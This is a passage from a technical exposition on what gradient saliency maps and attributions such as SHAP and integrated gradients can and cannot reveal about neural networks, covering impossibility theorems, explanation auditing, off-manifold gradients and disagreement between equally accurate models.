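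For networks with one hidden layer of m units, the usual bound is 2BC/√n, where B now limits the total size of the output weights and C the typical length of an input. If the gradient is within τ of a target network's gradient at almost every input, the bound becomes 3τmC/√n, which is tighter when τ is below two thirds of B/m, the average output weight allowed per unit. The proof again uses jumps in the gradient. If a unit in one network has no counterpart with the same border in the other, then in some region it alone accounts for the difference between the gradients, so its output weight can't exceed τ.

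That bound assumes nearly correct gradients almost everywhere, which a few maps can't guarantee. Pukdee and colleagues trained two-layer networks with exact gradients at 20 inputs and found that penalising wrong gradients there gave less accurate gradients at new inputs. They got better results by alternately training two networks, one to fit the labels and one to satisfy the gradient constraint, with each learning from the other on unlabelled inputs. This method also worked better when the gradients were noisy.

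### Deeper networks and exact cancellation

Milli and colleagues left open whether their theorem extends to networks with more layers. A second-layer unit's border bends wherever it crosses a first-layer border, and the jump in the gradient across it depends on which first-layer units are on. One jump is therefore no longer enough to determine all of a unit's weights.

*An Exact Poly-Time Membership-Queries Algorithm for Extracting a Three-Layer ReLU Network* (Daniely and Granot, 2021) gives an algorithm that uses only a network's outputs. It recovers networks with one hidden layer of any width, including biases, and many networks with two hidden layers if the first is no wider than the input. The algorithm picks either direction for a unit and corrects the result with a linear term, as in the two versions of f above, so it doesn't need to work out which way the unit faces. It computes the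 linear formula around an input from d + 1 outputs, where d is the number of input coordinates, so someone with gradients could skip most of that work.

A later result seems to contradict this. *Finite Probes Suffice* (Sarangi, Sverdlov and colleagues, 2026) proves that no fixed, finite set of inputs can identify every ReLU network from its outputs, even among networks with three hidden units, because three ReLUs can form a narrow hat function that is zero at all the chosen inputs.

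The two results are compatible because a hat needs weights that cancel exactly, and Daniely and Granot exclude such networks, which occupy zero volume in the space of possible weights. The four ReLUs that gave the model f(x) = x a false slope of −5 near zero have output weights 3, −9, 9 and −3. These add up to zero, so the slope outside the bump is still 1. If the second weight were −9.001, the slope to the right of the bump would be 0.999, and an exact map there would show the difference. Trained networks are unlikely to contain exact cancellations by accident, but someone could build one in on purpose.

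Sarangi and colleagues prove that if a network has a known architecture with q parameters and analytic activation functions, such as tanh or the sigmoid, its outputs at almost any 2q + 1 inputs determine the function. The entries of the gradient are also analytic, so the same theorem applies to them. Almost any 2q + 1 gradient maps therefore determine the gradient everywhere, which determines the model up to a constant. For a network with a million parameters, about two million maps are enough.

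This guarantee requires perfect precision, because a smooth network can approximate a hat so closely that its outputs and gradients at the mapped inputs differ from zero by less than a computer can represent. For ReLU networks, Sarangi and colleagues prove an approximate result that is more useful in practice. With enough random inputs, any network of the same architecture that matches the original's outputs on those inputs is probably close to it on average. For a fixed accuracy, the number of inputs grows in proportion to the number of layers times q·ln q.

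For deeper networks, *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) gives an algorithm that recovers the weights from outputs, but only for networks whose units apply a fixed even power and whose output is a convex function of the input. With L layers, the number of queries includes a factor of roughly r to the power L², where r measures the width. For three layers and a width of 10, that factor is about a billion.

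Predicting a network's outputs doesn't require recovering its weights, which isn't always possible. In *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, Grillo and Montúfar (2026) prove that every ReLU architecture with at least two inputs and two units in each hidden layer has some networks whose function determines their weights, up to reordering and rescaling the units. But they also construct networks with no removable units whose weights can vary continuously without changing the function. We can't distinguish between those sets of weights even with exact saliency maps at every input, but they all give the same predictions.

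### Noise

The exact algorithms can fail when the gradients or outputs they use contain small errors. Milli and colleagues' algorithm searches for borders by checking whether two gradients differ at all. With any noise they always do, so it would report borders that don't exist. Ignoring differences below a threshold would fix that, but the algorithm would then miss units whose jumps are smaller than the noise. *Provably Learning Attention with Queries* (2026) describes the same problem with an exact algorithm for attention, a main component of language models. Even tiny errors in the outputs can change that algorithm's result significantly. A modified version tolerates small errors, using a number of queries proportional to the square of the input dimension, but it needs an additional assumption about the weights.

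Training a copy is less fragile because it doesn't require an exact match. It has worked on deeper networks, but it takes many more queries. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that use explanations, describes MEGEX, which copies image classifiers by generating its own queries instead of using real images. On CIFAR-10, MEGEX reached 81% accuracy with 2.5 million queries that returned gradients, compared with 20 million for a similar method that used only outputs. With 20 million queries, MEGEX reached 92%.

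## Using attributions to test a claim about a model's behaviour

People often want an explanation to answer a single question about a model. A loan applicant may want to know whether a higher income would lower the predicted risk of default, and a developer may want to know whether an image classifier relies on a watermark. Neither needs to reconstruct the model. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022; published in PNAS in January 2024) examines attributions, which give each input feature a score. It proves that for a large family of methods, including integrated gradients, these scores are not guaranteed to answer such questions better than a coin toss unless the user knows something else about the model.

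### A claim as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues fix an input x, a feature j and a distance δ, and ask what the model does as feature j moves by up to δ in either direction. The user has two competing hypotheses about this. For the watermark they could be:

- Null hypothesis: the output stays constant.
- Alternative hypothesis: the output varies by a significant amount.

For the loan, one hypothesis is that the output rises with income and the other is that it falls.

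A test takes the scores and returns a probability of rejecting the null hypothesis. Its specificity is the probability that it keeps the null hypothesis when that is true, and its sensitivity is the probability that it rejects the null hypothesis when that is false. Both are guarantees that must hold for every model in the class. A perfect test has a specificity and sensitivity of 1. A test that rejects 30% of the time, whatever the scores are, has a specificity of 0.7 and a sensitivity of 0.3. The two add up to 1 for any test that rejects with a fixed probability, which is what "random guessing" means in the theorem.

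### Which methods the theorem covers

The theorem applies to attribution methods that are complete and linear. Completeness again means that the scores add up to the change in output from the baseline, or from the average output over several baselines. Linearity here means that when a model is a sum of separate functions, one for each feature, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function.

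Integrated gradients has both properties, and so does SHAP, a popular method based on an idea from game theory. SHAP starts at the baseline and switches the features to their actual values one at a time. A feature's score is the change in output when that feature is switched, averaged over all possible orders.

Take the running example, f(x1, x2) = 2·max(0, x1 − x2) + x2, at (3, 1) with a baseline of (0, 0). If x1 is changed from its baseline value first, the output rises from 0 to 6 and then falls to 5. If x2 is changed first, the output rises from 0 to 1 and then to 5. Averaging each input's contribution over the two orders gives SHAP scores of 5 for x1 and 0 for x2, although raising x2 slightly from 1 lowers the output at a rate of 1. At (1, 3), the scores are 1 for x1 and 2 for x2, although small changes in x1 have no effect there. Even in this tiny network, a feature's SHAP score doesn't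 show whether small changes to that feature affect the output.

The theorem also requires the class of possible models to be "moderately rich", which means roughly that it contains the piecewise linear functions. ReLU networks meet this condition easily. For any complete and linear method, and any test based on its scores, Bilodeau and colleagues then prove that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

### Two models with the same score

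A pair of models with one input is enough to see why. Let the baseline be 0 and let the input be 2.

- Model A is max(0, x).
- Model B is 3·max(0, x) − 4·max(0, x − 1).

| Input | Output of A | Output of B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 | 1 |

With a single feature, completeness requires the score to equal f(2) − f(0), so integrated gradients and SHAP both give 2 for both models. But between 1 and 3, model A's output rises steadily while model B's falls.

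Suppose a test rejects the claim "the output rises" with probability p when given a score of 2. It then rejects the claim with probability p for both A and B. This is wrong for A, so the test's specificity is at most 1 − p, and correct for B, so its sensitivity is at most p. Their sum is at most 1 for any p. Telling the user the outputs at 0 and 2 would not help, because A and B have the same outputs there too.

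With more features, the proof uses models that are sums of one function per feature. Linearity and completeness together force the score of feature j to be its function's value at the input minus the function's average value over the baselines. We can therefore give the function any shape in a neighbourhood of the input and adjust it outside to produce any score we want. This requires some of the baselines to lie outside that neighbourhood. If the baseline were 1.5 instead of 0, the score would be 0.5 for A and −0.5 for B, and its sign would give the right answer.

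For a sum of one-feature functions, occlusion gives the same scores as integrated gradients when both use the same single baseline, although occlusion is not complete in general. The pair above is also a counterexample for occlusion.

The impossibility theorem concerns a test that uses the scores at one input, so it is consistent with the earlier result that integrated gradients at every input determine a model up to a constant. A and B have the same score at 2, but at 2.1 their scores are 2.1 and 1.9, so a second score nearby would distinguish them.

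### The plain gradient

The plain gradient is not complete, so the theorem does not cover it, and it does better on one of the questions. At 2, the gradient is 1 for A and −1 for B. If the user knows that the output changes in one direction at a nonzero rate throughout the neighbourhood, the sign of the gradient always gives that direction.

The applicant may also want to know the effect of a sizeable rise in income, which the gradient can't show. Bilodeau and colleagues describe the gradient as easy to compute but very local. Let model C be max(0, x) − 3·max(0, x − 2.1). At x = 2, it has the same output, gradient and integrated gradient as A. Raising the input to 3 increases A's output from 2 to 3 but reduces C's from 2 to 0.3, so a user who has both kinds of map still can't tell whether the output will rise or fall.

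For the watermark question, a nonzero gradient proves that the output varies, but a zero gradient doesn't prove that it is constant, as the running example showed at (1, 3). A test that rejects "constant" whenever the gradient is nonzero has a specificity of 1, but the sensitivity it can guarantee is 0, so in the worst case it is no better than always answering "constant".

### What happened with trained networks

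To measure how often the scores mislead in practice, which a theorem about guarantees doesn't show, Bilodeau and colleagues repeatedly trained neural networks to high accuracy on real data. They computed SHAP and integrated gradients for various features and compared the answers with what the networks did. For example, they asked whether the output rises or falls with a feature (the loan type of question) in networks trained on wine quality data, and whether it varies with a feature at all (the watermark type) in networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs.

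In both examples, each pair of sensitivity and specificity added up to about 1, as expected from random guessing, and the tests' accuracy was no better than guessing either. Guessing can be right more than half the time. If 80% of the cases were rises, someone who always answered "rises" would be right 80% of the time without looking at any map. Readers therefore can't tell from 80% accuracy whether an attribution method beats guessing unless the study also reports how common each answer was.

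These results matter more than the theorem for anyone who works with ordinary networks, because they come from networks that nobody designed to mislead. A user who wants to infer a direction or a dependence from a single score now has to show that the inference is justified, although the results don't establish that the scores are equally useless for every dataset, feature and distance δ.

### Asking the model directly

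Bilodeau and colleagues propose stating the question precisely and then running the model enough times to answer it. One run is sometimes enough. For example, to find out whether raising the input from 2 to 3 would raise the output, we can compute the output at 3 and compare it with the output at 2.

The watermark question takes more runs, because the output might change anywhere in the neighbourhood. Suppose we know that the output never changes faster than L per unit of the feature, and we care about changes of at least ε. Bilodeau and colleagues give a test that runs the model n times, with a specificity of 1 and a sensitivity of

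1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 6, δ = 1 and ε = 0.1, each run has about a 3.3% chance of exposing the change, and 89 runs bring the sensitivity to 95%. The formula overestimates this chance if we measure the change from the output at x and pick the test points uniformly at random. The change might then occupy only a stretch of length ε/L at one edge of the neighbourhood, which has length 2δ. In that case, the chance per run falls to ε/(2Lδ), or 0.8%, and we need about 360 runs.

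Evenly spaced points work better than random ones. If neighbouring points are slightly less than 2ε/L apart, a change of ε between them can't go undetected, so about Lδ/ε runs (about 60 in this example) are enough to answer the question with certainty.

The number of runs needed rises steeply if the question is about several features changing together. As with maps under a curvature bound, the test points must be close enough together that no peak can go undetected between them. With the same numbers, that takes at least 4,600 runs for two features and over 400,000 for three. Direct queries are therefore a good way to check a claim about one feature, but they are poorly suited to searching for an unknown combination of pixels.

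### Are real models worst cases?

A natural objection to the theorem is that it covers every model in a huge class, while the user has one model, produced by ordinary training. *Sum-of-Parts* (2023), which proposes scoring groups of features instead of single ones, argues that the result is unsurprising because nobody should expect a linear explanation to capture a highly nonlinear model. It gives its own impossibility results for very simple functions with one group of correlated features, and argues that these are more troubling.

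The criticism is fair when applied to the theorem's general statement but less fair when applied to its proof, because models A and B are not highly nonlinear. B differs from A by a single bend on the line between the baseline and the input, whereas a trained network usually has a great many bends along such a line.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, also see the theorem as a consequence of assuming too little about the model. They consider methods that are complete and linear and that give a score of zero to any feature the model never uses. For a smooth model, they show that the scores from any such method equal the gradient times the difference between the input and the baseline, plus a remainder that comes from the model's curvature. Under the stronger assumption that the model is nearly linear, the scores can show the direction of a feature's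 effect, as the gradient does.

Their bound on the remainder assumes that a tiny change in a model's outputs can change the scores only slightly. SHAP satisfies this assumption, but integrated gradients does not. The function ε·sin((x1 − x2)/ε) never exceeds ε in absolute value, yet its integrated gradients at (1, 1), with a baseline of zero, are 1 and −1 however small ε is.

For integrated gradients, the score of feature j divided by (xⱼ − x′ⱼ) is the average of the j-th gradient entry along the line from the baseline to the input. If the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, this average differs from the entry at the input by at most β/2 times the length of the line. In the one-input example, the average is 1 and the length is 2, so the slope at the input is at least 1 − β. If β is below 1, a score of 2 therefore proves that the output is rising at x = 2. For an image with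 10,000 pixels between 0 and 1, the line from a black baseline can be 100 units long. The bound on the difference is then 50β, which is useful only for a network that is very close to linear.

Other restrictions can also help. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP is fully uninformative about decision trees of unlimited depth but informative once the user knows a limit on the depth. Another restriction is to use networks without biases, which Hesse and colleagues trained with little loss of accuracy. In these networks, integrated gradients from zero equal gradient times input, so a nonzero score reveals whether the output rises or falls as that feature increases near the input. This class excludes Model B, whose second ReLU has a bias.

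The reply is correct that a restriction on the model can make the scores useful, but the user has to know that the restriction holds. Nobody has shown that ordinary training is a sufficient restriction, and the wine and CIFAR-10 networks were also produced by ordinary training.

Another way to make valid claims is to choose a hypothesis that the scores can support. *SHAP-XRT* (Teneggi, Bharti and colleagues, 2022) relates SHAP to statistical tests of whether, for a given input, the model's output is independent of a feature once some of the other features are known. For binary classifiers, it proves that the individual changes in output that SHAP averages give upper and lower bounds on the expected p-values of these tests. A p-value is the probability of a result at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis is true. This supports claims about a feature's statistical importance,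 but it doesn't establish how the output would change if the applicant's income rose.

### Does the model use a feature at all?

Scientists often want to drop the features a model doesn't use. A common practice is to average the absolute SHAP scores of each feature over the data and discard the features with the lowest averages. Bhattacharjee, Frohnapfel and von Luxburg (2025), in *How to safely discard features based on aggregate SHAP values*, show that this can fail even if a feature's score is exactly zero at every data point. Their example has data on a ring, but a smaller one is possible. Suppose the data consist of three equally common points, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (2, 1), and the model has these outputs:

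| | x1 = 0 | x1 = 1 | x1 = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x2 = 0 | 1 | −1 | 0 |
| x2 = 1 | −5 | 5 | 0 |

The model uses x1, because changing the input from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the output from 1 to −1. The usual version of SHAP adds features one at a time and fills in those not yet added with values from the data, ignoring any dependence between features. At (0, 0), if x1 is added first, the average output moves from 0 to (2/3)·1 + (1/3)·(−5) = −1. If x1 is added second, the output moves from 0 to 1. These changes average to zero, and the same happens at the other two data points, so x1 appears to have no effect.

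The example depends on the model's outputs of −5 and 5 at two combinations of values that never occur in the data, where the SHAP scores of x1 are −3 and 3. Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove more generally that a feature's score is zero at every combination of values that the features take individually in the data if and only if the model ignores the feature on all those combinations. They also prove a version for small average scores. To produce such combinations, they recommend shuffling each column of the data independently before computing the scores.

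### Checking explanations from someone else

Another problem for the loan applicant is that the bank computes the explanation and might make it up. In *Auditing Local Explanations is Hard*, Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg (2024) asked whether customers could catch this by pooling the decisions and explanations they received. In the paper, an explanation is a simple classifier together with a region where it is supposed to match the model. For a gradient, the classifier is linear and the region is a ball around the input. An auditor sees a random sample of inputs with the model's decisions and explanations, and has to estimate what fraction of the explanations disagree with the model in more than a tolerable share of their regions.

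To check an explanation, the auditor needs other data points that fall inside its region. The number of explained points needed therefore depends on the share of all data that falls in the smallest region, which Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg call locality, λ. They prove that this number must grow almost in proportion to 1/λ, and that a number roughly proportional to 1/λ is enough. If the smallest region holds one data point in a billion and the auditor wants both tolerances at 0.01, their bound implies that 73,000 explained points are too few. With that many, any auditing method would give a wrong estimate at least a third of the time for some model and set of explanations.

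Regions can be far smaller than that. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg place data on three concentric spheres in d dimensions, with the middle sphere in one class and the inner and outer spheres in the other. Any linear explanation for a point on the outer sphere either gets at least a sixth of its region wrong or covers at most 3^(1−d) of the data. That limit is about one data point in 20,000 with 10 features and one in 10⁴⁷ with 100.

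The spheres are an artificial example, and Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg did not measure λ for real saliency maps. They looked at SmoothGrad maps and argued that each follows the outlines of its own image so closely that the linear classifier it implies would hardly work on another photograph. This is plausible, but a gradient map normally comes without a stated region where the explanation is supposed to hold, so the bank could also escape the audit by never specifying one.

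The obstacle largely disappears if the auditor can run the model. About 740 runs on inputs drawn at random from the region are enough to estimate the share of disagreements to within 5 percentage points, with 95% confidence, however small the region is. The auditor still has to generate realistic inputs from the region, and the bank has to allow the runs. Bhattacharjee and von Luxburg conclude that customers who see only decisions and explanations can never guarantee that the explanations are truthful, and that the task requires a third party with more access to the model.

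## How close maps and close predictions are linked

If two models have equal gradients, their outputs differ only by a constant. Separately trained models practically never have identical gradients, so this theorem doesn't directly apply to them. If their gradients are close, the difference between their outputs is nearly constant, though it can vary more between inputs that are farther apart. However, two models can have almost the same outputs and very different gradients.

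### From close maps to close predictions

Suppose the gradients of f and g differ by a vector of length at most δ at every input in a convex region. Let D be the region's diameter, which is the largest distance between two of its points, and let h = g − f. The straight segment between any two inputs a and b stays in the region, and h changes along it by at most δ per unit of distance. So

|h(b) − h(a)| ≤ δ·‖b − a‖ ≤ δD.

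If we fix a and let c = h(a), then g(x) is within δD of f(x) + c for every x. Choosing c halfway between the largest and smallest values of h reduces the error bound to δD/2. If the region isn't convex, the length of the shortest path within it replaces the straight-line distance.

For images, D is large. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 numbers, and if each lies between 0 and 1, a black image and a white one are √150,528, or about 388, apart. With δ = 0.01, the change in output from black to white can still differ by 3.9 between the two models. If the output is the dog logit minus the cat logit, a change of 3.9 can raise the probability of "dog" from 0.5 to 0.98.

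A tiny change to the maps can be enough to reach this bound. Suppose g is f plus 0.000026 times the sum of all the pixel values. Every entry of every map changes by only 0.000026, too little to see in a picture, but the output for the white image rises by 3.9 relative to the output for the black one. The bound is tighter for more similar images. Two images that differ by 0.1 in every pixel value are 39 apart, so the change in output from one image to the other can differ by at most 0.39 between the two models.

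### The average difference

The Poincaré inequality bounds the typical difference instead of the largest one. Pick an input uniformly at random from a bounded convex region, and let c be the average of h over the region. Then

average of (h − c)² ≤ (D/π)² · average of ‖∇h‖².

A few inputs where the maps differ a lot now have little effect on the bound. For a cube with sides of length 1, we can also replace D/π with 1/π, however many pixels there are. If the root-mean-square difference between the gradients is 0.01, the root-mean-square difference between the outputs, after removing the constant offset between them, is at most 0.0032.

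This is less than a thousandth of 3.9, because nearly all images in the cube look like noise. Their bright and dark pixels balance out, so the sum of the pixel values hardly varies between images.

Photographs are not spread uniformly over the cube, and for other distributions the constant can be much larger. Suppose the models have one input, with 49.95% of the data between 0 and 1, another 49.95% between 2 and 3, and only 0.1% in the gap. Let h, the difference between two models' outputs, be 0 in the left group, rise steadily by 10 across the gap, and stay at 10 in the right group. The root-mean-square gradient of h is only 0.32, but h typically differs from its average by 5. The two models therefore have the same maps for 99.9% of the data but disagree by 10 about the difference between the groups. This is an approximate version of the problem with the asthma variable, where no patients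 lay between the groups.

### From close predictions to close maps

As we saw, adding 0.001·sin(10,000x) to a model changes its output by at most 0.001 but can change its slope by 10. A higher-frequency wave of the same height would change the slope even more, so close outputs alone don't limit how different the maps can be.

A curvature bound restores the link. The Landau inequality says that if |h| ≤ ε and |h″| ≤ B along the whole line, then

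|h′| ≤ √(2εB).

To see why, suppose h has slope s > 0 at some point. The slope can fall by at most B per unit of distance, so it stays positive for a distance of at least s/B on both sides. Over that stretch h rises by at least s²/B. But h always lies between −ε and ε, so it can't rise by more than 2ε. Therefore s² ≤ 2εB. The same argument works for a negative slope.

If the slopes of f and g each change by at most β per unit of distance, the slope of their difference changes by at most 2β, so B = 2β. For β = 10, the limits are:

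| Largest difference between outputs | Largest difference between slopes |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.001 | 0.2 |
| 0.00001 | 0.02 |

Because of the square root, the outputs must be four times as close to halve the slope limit. The wave above can exceed the slope limit of 0.2 because its curvature reaches 100,000.

With more inputs, we can apply the inequality along the line on which the two gradients differ most, which gives the same limits on the length of their difference. Whether a difference of 0.2 is small depends on how long the gradients are. If each is 0.1 long, the two maps could point in opposite directions.

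ReLU networks have no curvature bound, because their slopes jump at creases, but if two networks have close outputs, that can still limit the average difference between their slopes. For two networks with one input between 0 and 1, let h be the difference between their outputs, and suppose its size is never more than ε. Let M be the largest size of h′ and J the total size of the jumps in h′. Integration by parts shows that the average of h′² is at most ε(2M + J). With ε = 0.001, M = 6 and J = 50, the root-mean-square slope difference is at most 0.25. If h were a zigzag with slopes of ±10 that stayed within 0.001 of zero, it would need about 5,000 creases, and J would be about 100,000.

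### Classifiers that agree only on the label

Equal labels constrain gradients much less than close outputs do. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, proved that two classifiers can give the same label to every input but have unrelated gradients nearly everywhere. For any two-class classifier and any bounded, continuous, piecewise differentiable function, there is another classifier that gives the same labels as the first and has the gradients of the chosen function everywhere except in an arbitrarily thin strip around the decision boundary.

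For example, suppose a classifier has the score x and answers "yes" when its score is positive. A second classifier uses the same rule, but its score is sin(5x) + 2 for x above 0.01 and sin(5x) − 2 for x below −0.01, and it rises steeply through zero in the strip between. The two classifiers give the same labels, but the first has a slope of 1 everywhere, while the second has slopes between −5 and 5 outside the strip. A bound on curvature would limit how thin the strip can be, but it wouldn't determine the slopes outside it, because a label depends only on the sign of the score.

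### Gradient components that point off the data

These comparisons of outputs all covered a full region of inputs. In practice, people compare models on data, which may fill only a thin surface within such a region. Two models can then have the same output at every data point but different gradients there.

*Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (Anders, Pasliev et al., 2020) gives an example in which every loan applicant pays 40% of income in tax. The scores 0.1·income and 0.25·tax are then equal for every applicant. Their gradients with respect to (income, tax) are (0.1, 0) and (0, 0.25), so one map attributes the score entirely to income and the other entirely to tax. Since 0.4·income − tax is zero for every applicant, adding any multiple of it to a score leaves every applicant's score unchanged. Adding ten times this quantity to the first score changes its gradient to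 (4.1, −10).

These models are linear, so their curvature is already zero and bounding it doesn't help. Landau's argument requires the outputs to be close on both sides of the input, along the direction in which the gradients differ. No applicant lies in that direction, because an applicant there would pay a different share of their income in tax.

Anders and colleagues proved a general version for data on a smooth, closed surface. Any smooth function on the surface extends to the whole space, and we can freely choose the extension's derivatives at right angles to the surface. The values on the surface fix only the derivatives along it. If the surface has d dimensions and the space has D, the outputs on the data leave D − d components of the gradient free at each point, which is probably most of them for photographs.

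They also state that, after suitable rescaling, the mean squared difference between the new gradient and any chosen map can be as small as d/D. This bound applies when the entries are measured in directions lined up with the surface. It can fail when they are measured in pixels, for instance if most of the gradient points along a single direction within the surface, such as overall brightness.

Their remedy is to keep only the part of the gradient that lies along the surface. In the tax example, both gradients then become about (0.086, 0.034), as does every other gradient consistent with the same scores. Exact outputs on the data therefore determine these projected maps. Finding the surface is difficult, however. For handwritten digits, Anders and colleagues fitted a flat sheet through each image's nearest neighbours. The CIFAR-10 photographs were too sparse for this, so they trained another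 network to learn the surface, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors.

Training might in principle remove the free components by itself. Srinivas and colleagues show that gradients lie along the data surface exactly when the model is robust to changes that point off it. But *The Manifold Hypothesis for Gradient-Based Explanations* finds that existing models' gradients align with the surface only imperfectly, and leaves open whether a better architecture or training method would fix this. Part of an ordinary saliency map may therefore show sensitivity to changes that never occur in the data.

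### Equally accurate networks with different gradients

Different training runs produce different gradient maps. Black and colleagues trained networks that differed only in their random starting weights or in a single training example. On German Credit, a credit-risk dataset, networks of similar accuracy shared on average fewer than two of their five most important features. *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed* (2019) had already reported that gradient maps differed between repeated runs on film reviews and on diabetes data.

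In *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning*, Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026) trained pools of 100 networks that differed in only one source of randomness: the starting weights, the order of the training data, or dropout, which switches off random units during training. For inputs to which two networks gave the same class, they compared the networks' maps from plain gradients, integrated gradients, occlusion and a fourth method.

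On three tabular datasets, the networks' top features generally overlapped least when the starting weights varied. On two sets of small images, the source of randomness mattered less. The networks' maps did not agree less when more networks had near-best accuracy.

*Do Input Gradients Highlight Discriminative Features?* (2021) seems to disagree, concluding that random starting weights have little influence on gradients after training. But the paper investigates why gradients highlight uninformative parts of an image. Networks could share that fault whatever their starting weights and still rank individual features differently.

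All these comparisons match networks by accuracy or by label, so the matched networks may still give different probabilities. Some of the disagreement between their maps probably reflects real differences in what the networks compute, not just free components or rapid waves.

### SHAP scores of models that give the same label

Much of the other evidence comes from SHAP scores instead of gradients. In *Hypothesis Class Determines Explanation*, Thackshanaramana (2026) trained four tree-based models and a logistic regression on each of 24 tabular datasets, with three random seeds. Thackshanaramana then calculated the rank correlation between the SHAP scores of each pair of models, using only the test cases that all five models labelled the same way (68.3% of test cases on average).

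In 35.4% of the 93,510 comparisons, the correlation was below 0.5. It averaged 0.68 between two tree-based models and 0.42 between a tree-based model and the logistic regression. The top-ranked features often differed too. On census data about income, they were mostly marital status, relationship and occupation for XGBoost, one of the tree-based models, and mostly education, sex and age for the logistic regression.

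The predictions that Thackshanaramana describes as identical only need matching labels, so one model might give a probability of 0.51 and the other 0.99. This matters because SHAP scores, unlike gradients, can't change much if the outputs barely change. If two models' outputs are within ε at every combination of features SHAP uses, each score differs by at most 2ε in the common version of SHAP that fills in missing features from the data. Large differences between SHAP scores therefore show that the models' outputs differ somewhere, perhaps at combinations of features that never occur together in the data. Small differences between scores can still change the ranking of features that are nearly tied.

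The 35.4% is therefore not an estimate for saliency maps. Nobody could repeat most of the study with gradients, because tree-based models have blank gradient maps. The most relevant result is from a smaller experiment with neural networks, where the correlation was below 0.5 in 34.4% of comparisons between two networks, compared with 10.0% between two tree-based models and 6.7% between two linear ones. Gradients could disagree more than this or less, but they lack SHAP's protection against rapid waves.

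Thackshanaramana attributes the disagreement mainly to the type of model, partly because XGBoost models with different seeds had identical rankings. That control is weak because XGBoost's default settings use every row and column of the data for each tree, so changing the seed has no effect. The experiment probably compared identical models.

In *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation* (2024, later revised), Wang, Ragodos and colleagues used 81 simulated datasets in which they knew each feature's true importance. For each dataset, they took the ten best models, all within 3 percentage points of each other in accuracy, and ranked the features by average absolute SHAP score. In one dataset, an extreme case, the same feature ranked first for one model and eleventh out of 20 for another. On average, a feature's rank varied across the ten models by about 10% of the number of features.

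They then tested whether agreement between the ten models is a sign that their rankings are right. Across the datasets, agreement between SHAP rankings correlated at 0.79 with how well a ranking matched the true one, while agreement between predicted labels correlated at only 0.09. For the direction of each feature's effect, the two correlations were nearly equal, at 0.33 and 0.34. These results concern how well an explanation describes the world, not how well it describes the model. A map can match a model's gradient exactly even if the model has learned the wrong relationship.

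### No single ranking for collinear features

In the simulations by Wang and colleagues, correlation between features was the main property of the data that went with wrong explanations. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved a related limit for collinear features, which are so strongly correlated that one can largely stand in for another. They consider rankings of features by overall importance, and define three properties:

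- Faithful: the ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever the model gives j a higher score.
- Stable: the same ranking applies to every model that training might produce.
- Complete: the ranking puts every pair of features in order, without ties.

No ranking is faithful, stable and complete if, for some pair of features j and k, training can produce one model in which j scores higher and another in which k scores higher. A complete ranking has to put one feature first, say j. If the ranking is also stable, it puts j first for both models, so it is unfaithful to the model in which k scores higher.

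The proof requires only that those two models exist, and collinearity makes us expect that they do. If swapping j and k leaves the data distribution unchanged, training is random and favours neither feature, and the scores are almost never tied, then j scores higher than k in half of all training runs and lower in the other half. Real features are rarely perfectly interchangeable, so how often the order changes has to be measured by experiment.

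Caraker and colleagues trained 50 XGBoost models on measurements of breast tumours. Two measures of size, with a correlation of 0.98, swapped places in the importance ranking in 48% of comparisons between models. Another pair, with a correlation of 0.82 but clearly different importance, swapped in only 2%. Some of the instability came from using different test data for each model, and fixing the test data reduced the share of all feature pairs that frequently swapped from 37% to 23%. In data on personal loans, three correlated pairs never swapped often enough to count as unstable, so correlation alone does not make a ranking unstable.

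These experiments mostly use SHAP, but the theorem applies to any overall importance score, including the average size of a gradient entry. The models 2·x1 + x2 and x1 + 2·x2 have different gradients, (2, 1) and (1, 2). But if x1 and x2 never differ by more than 0.01 in the data, the models' outputs never differ by more than 0.01. Collinear data lie close to a lower-dimensional surface, in this case the line x1 = x2, and the two gradients differ only in the direction perpendicular to it.

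The theorem leaves each gradient correct for its own model. Someone who wants to understand one particular model can give up stability and use that model's own map. Someone who wants a ranking that survives retraining can average the scores of many models, as Caraker and colleagues recommend, and accept ties between interchangeable features. For signed gradients, the average of the maps is exactly the gradient of the averaged model. The two models above average to 1.5·x1 + 1.5·x2, whose gradient, (1.5, 1.5), is stable but matches neither model's own gradient. This mismatch doesn't matter if the averaged model is the one in use. Black and colleagues found that such simple ensembles on average doubled the agreement between maps on key measures.

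## What experiments on trained networks show

Most of the counterexamples so far are functions designed to show that saliency maps can mislead. Ordinary training isn't designed to produce misleading maps, so we need experiments to find out how often the maps of trained networks mislead people in the same ways.

### Scrambling the network

If a saliency method gives the same map for a trained network and for one with random weights, the map contains nothing that the network learned. Adebayo and colleagues tested for this in 2018. They replaced the trained weights of Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, with random ones, starting at the output and working back block by block. After each step, they compared the new maps with the originals. They did the same with smaller networks trained to classify digits and clothing. In a second test, they trained networks on images with shuffled labels until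 the networks had memorised more than 95% of the labels, then compared their maps with those of networks trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed substantially in both tests. Guided backpropagation maps hardly changed, however many layers were randomized. Maps from gradient times input and integrated gradients still showed the outline of a bird after several blocks were randomized, and the absolute values of their scores kept similar rankings. But the rank correlation between the signed scores fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized.

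The absolute values of two gradient-times-input maps can have a high rank correlation just because the maps are zero at the same pixels. Suppose 80% of an image's pixels are zero and two networks have unrelated gradients. Both maps are then zero at those pixels. If tied pixels share their average rank, the rank correlation between the maps' absolute values is about 0.98, while the correlation between the signed maps is about zero.

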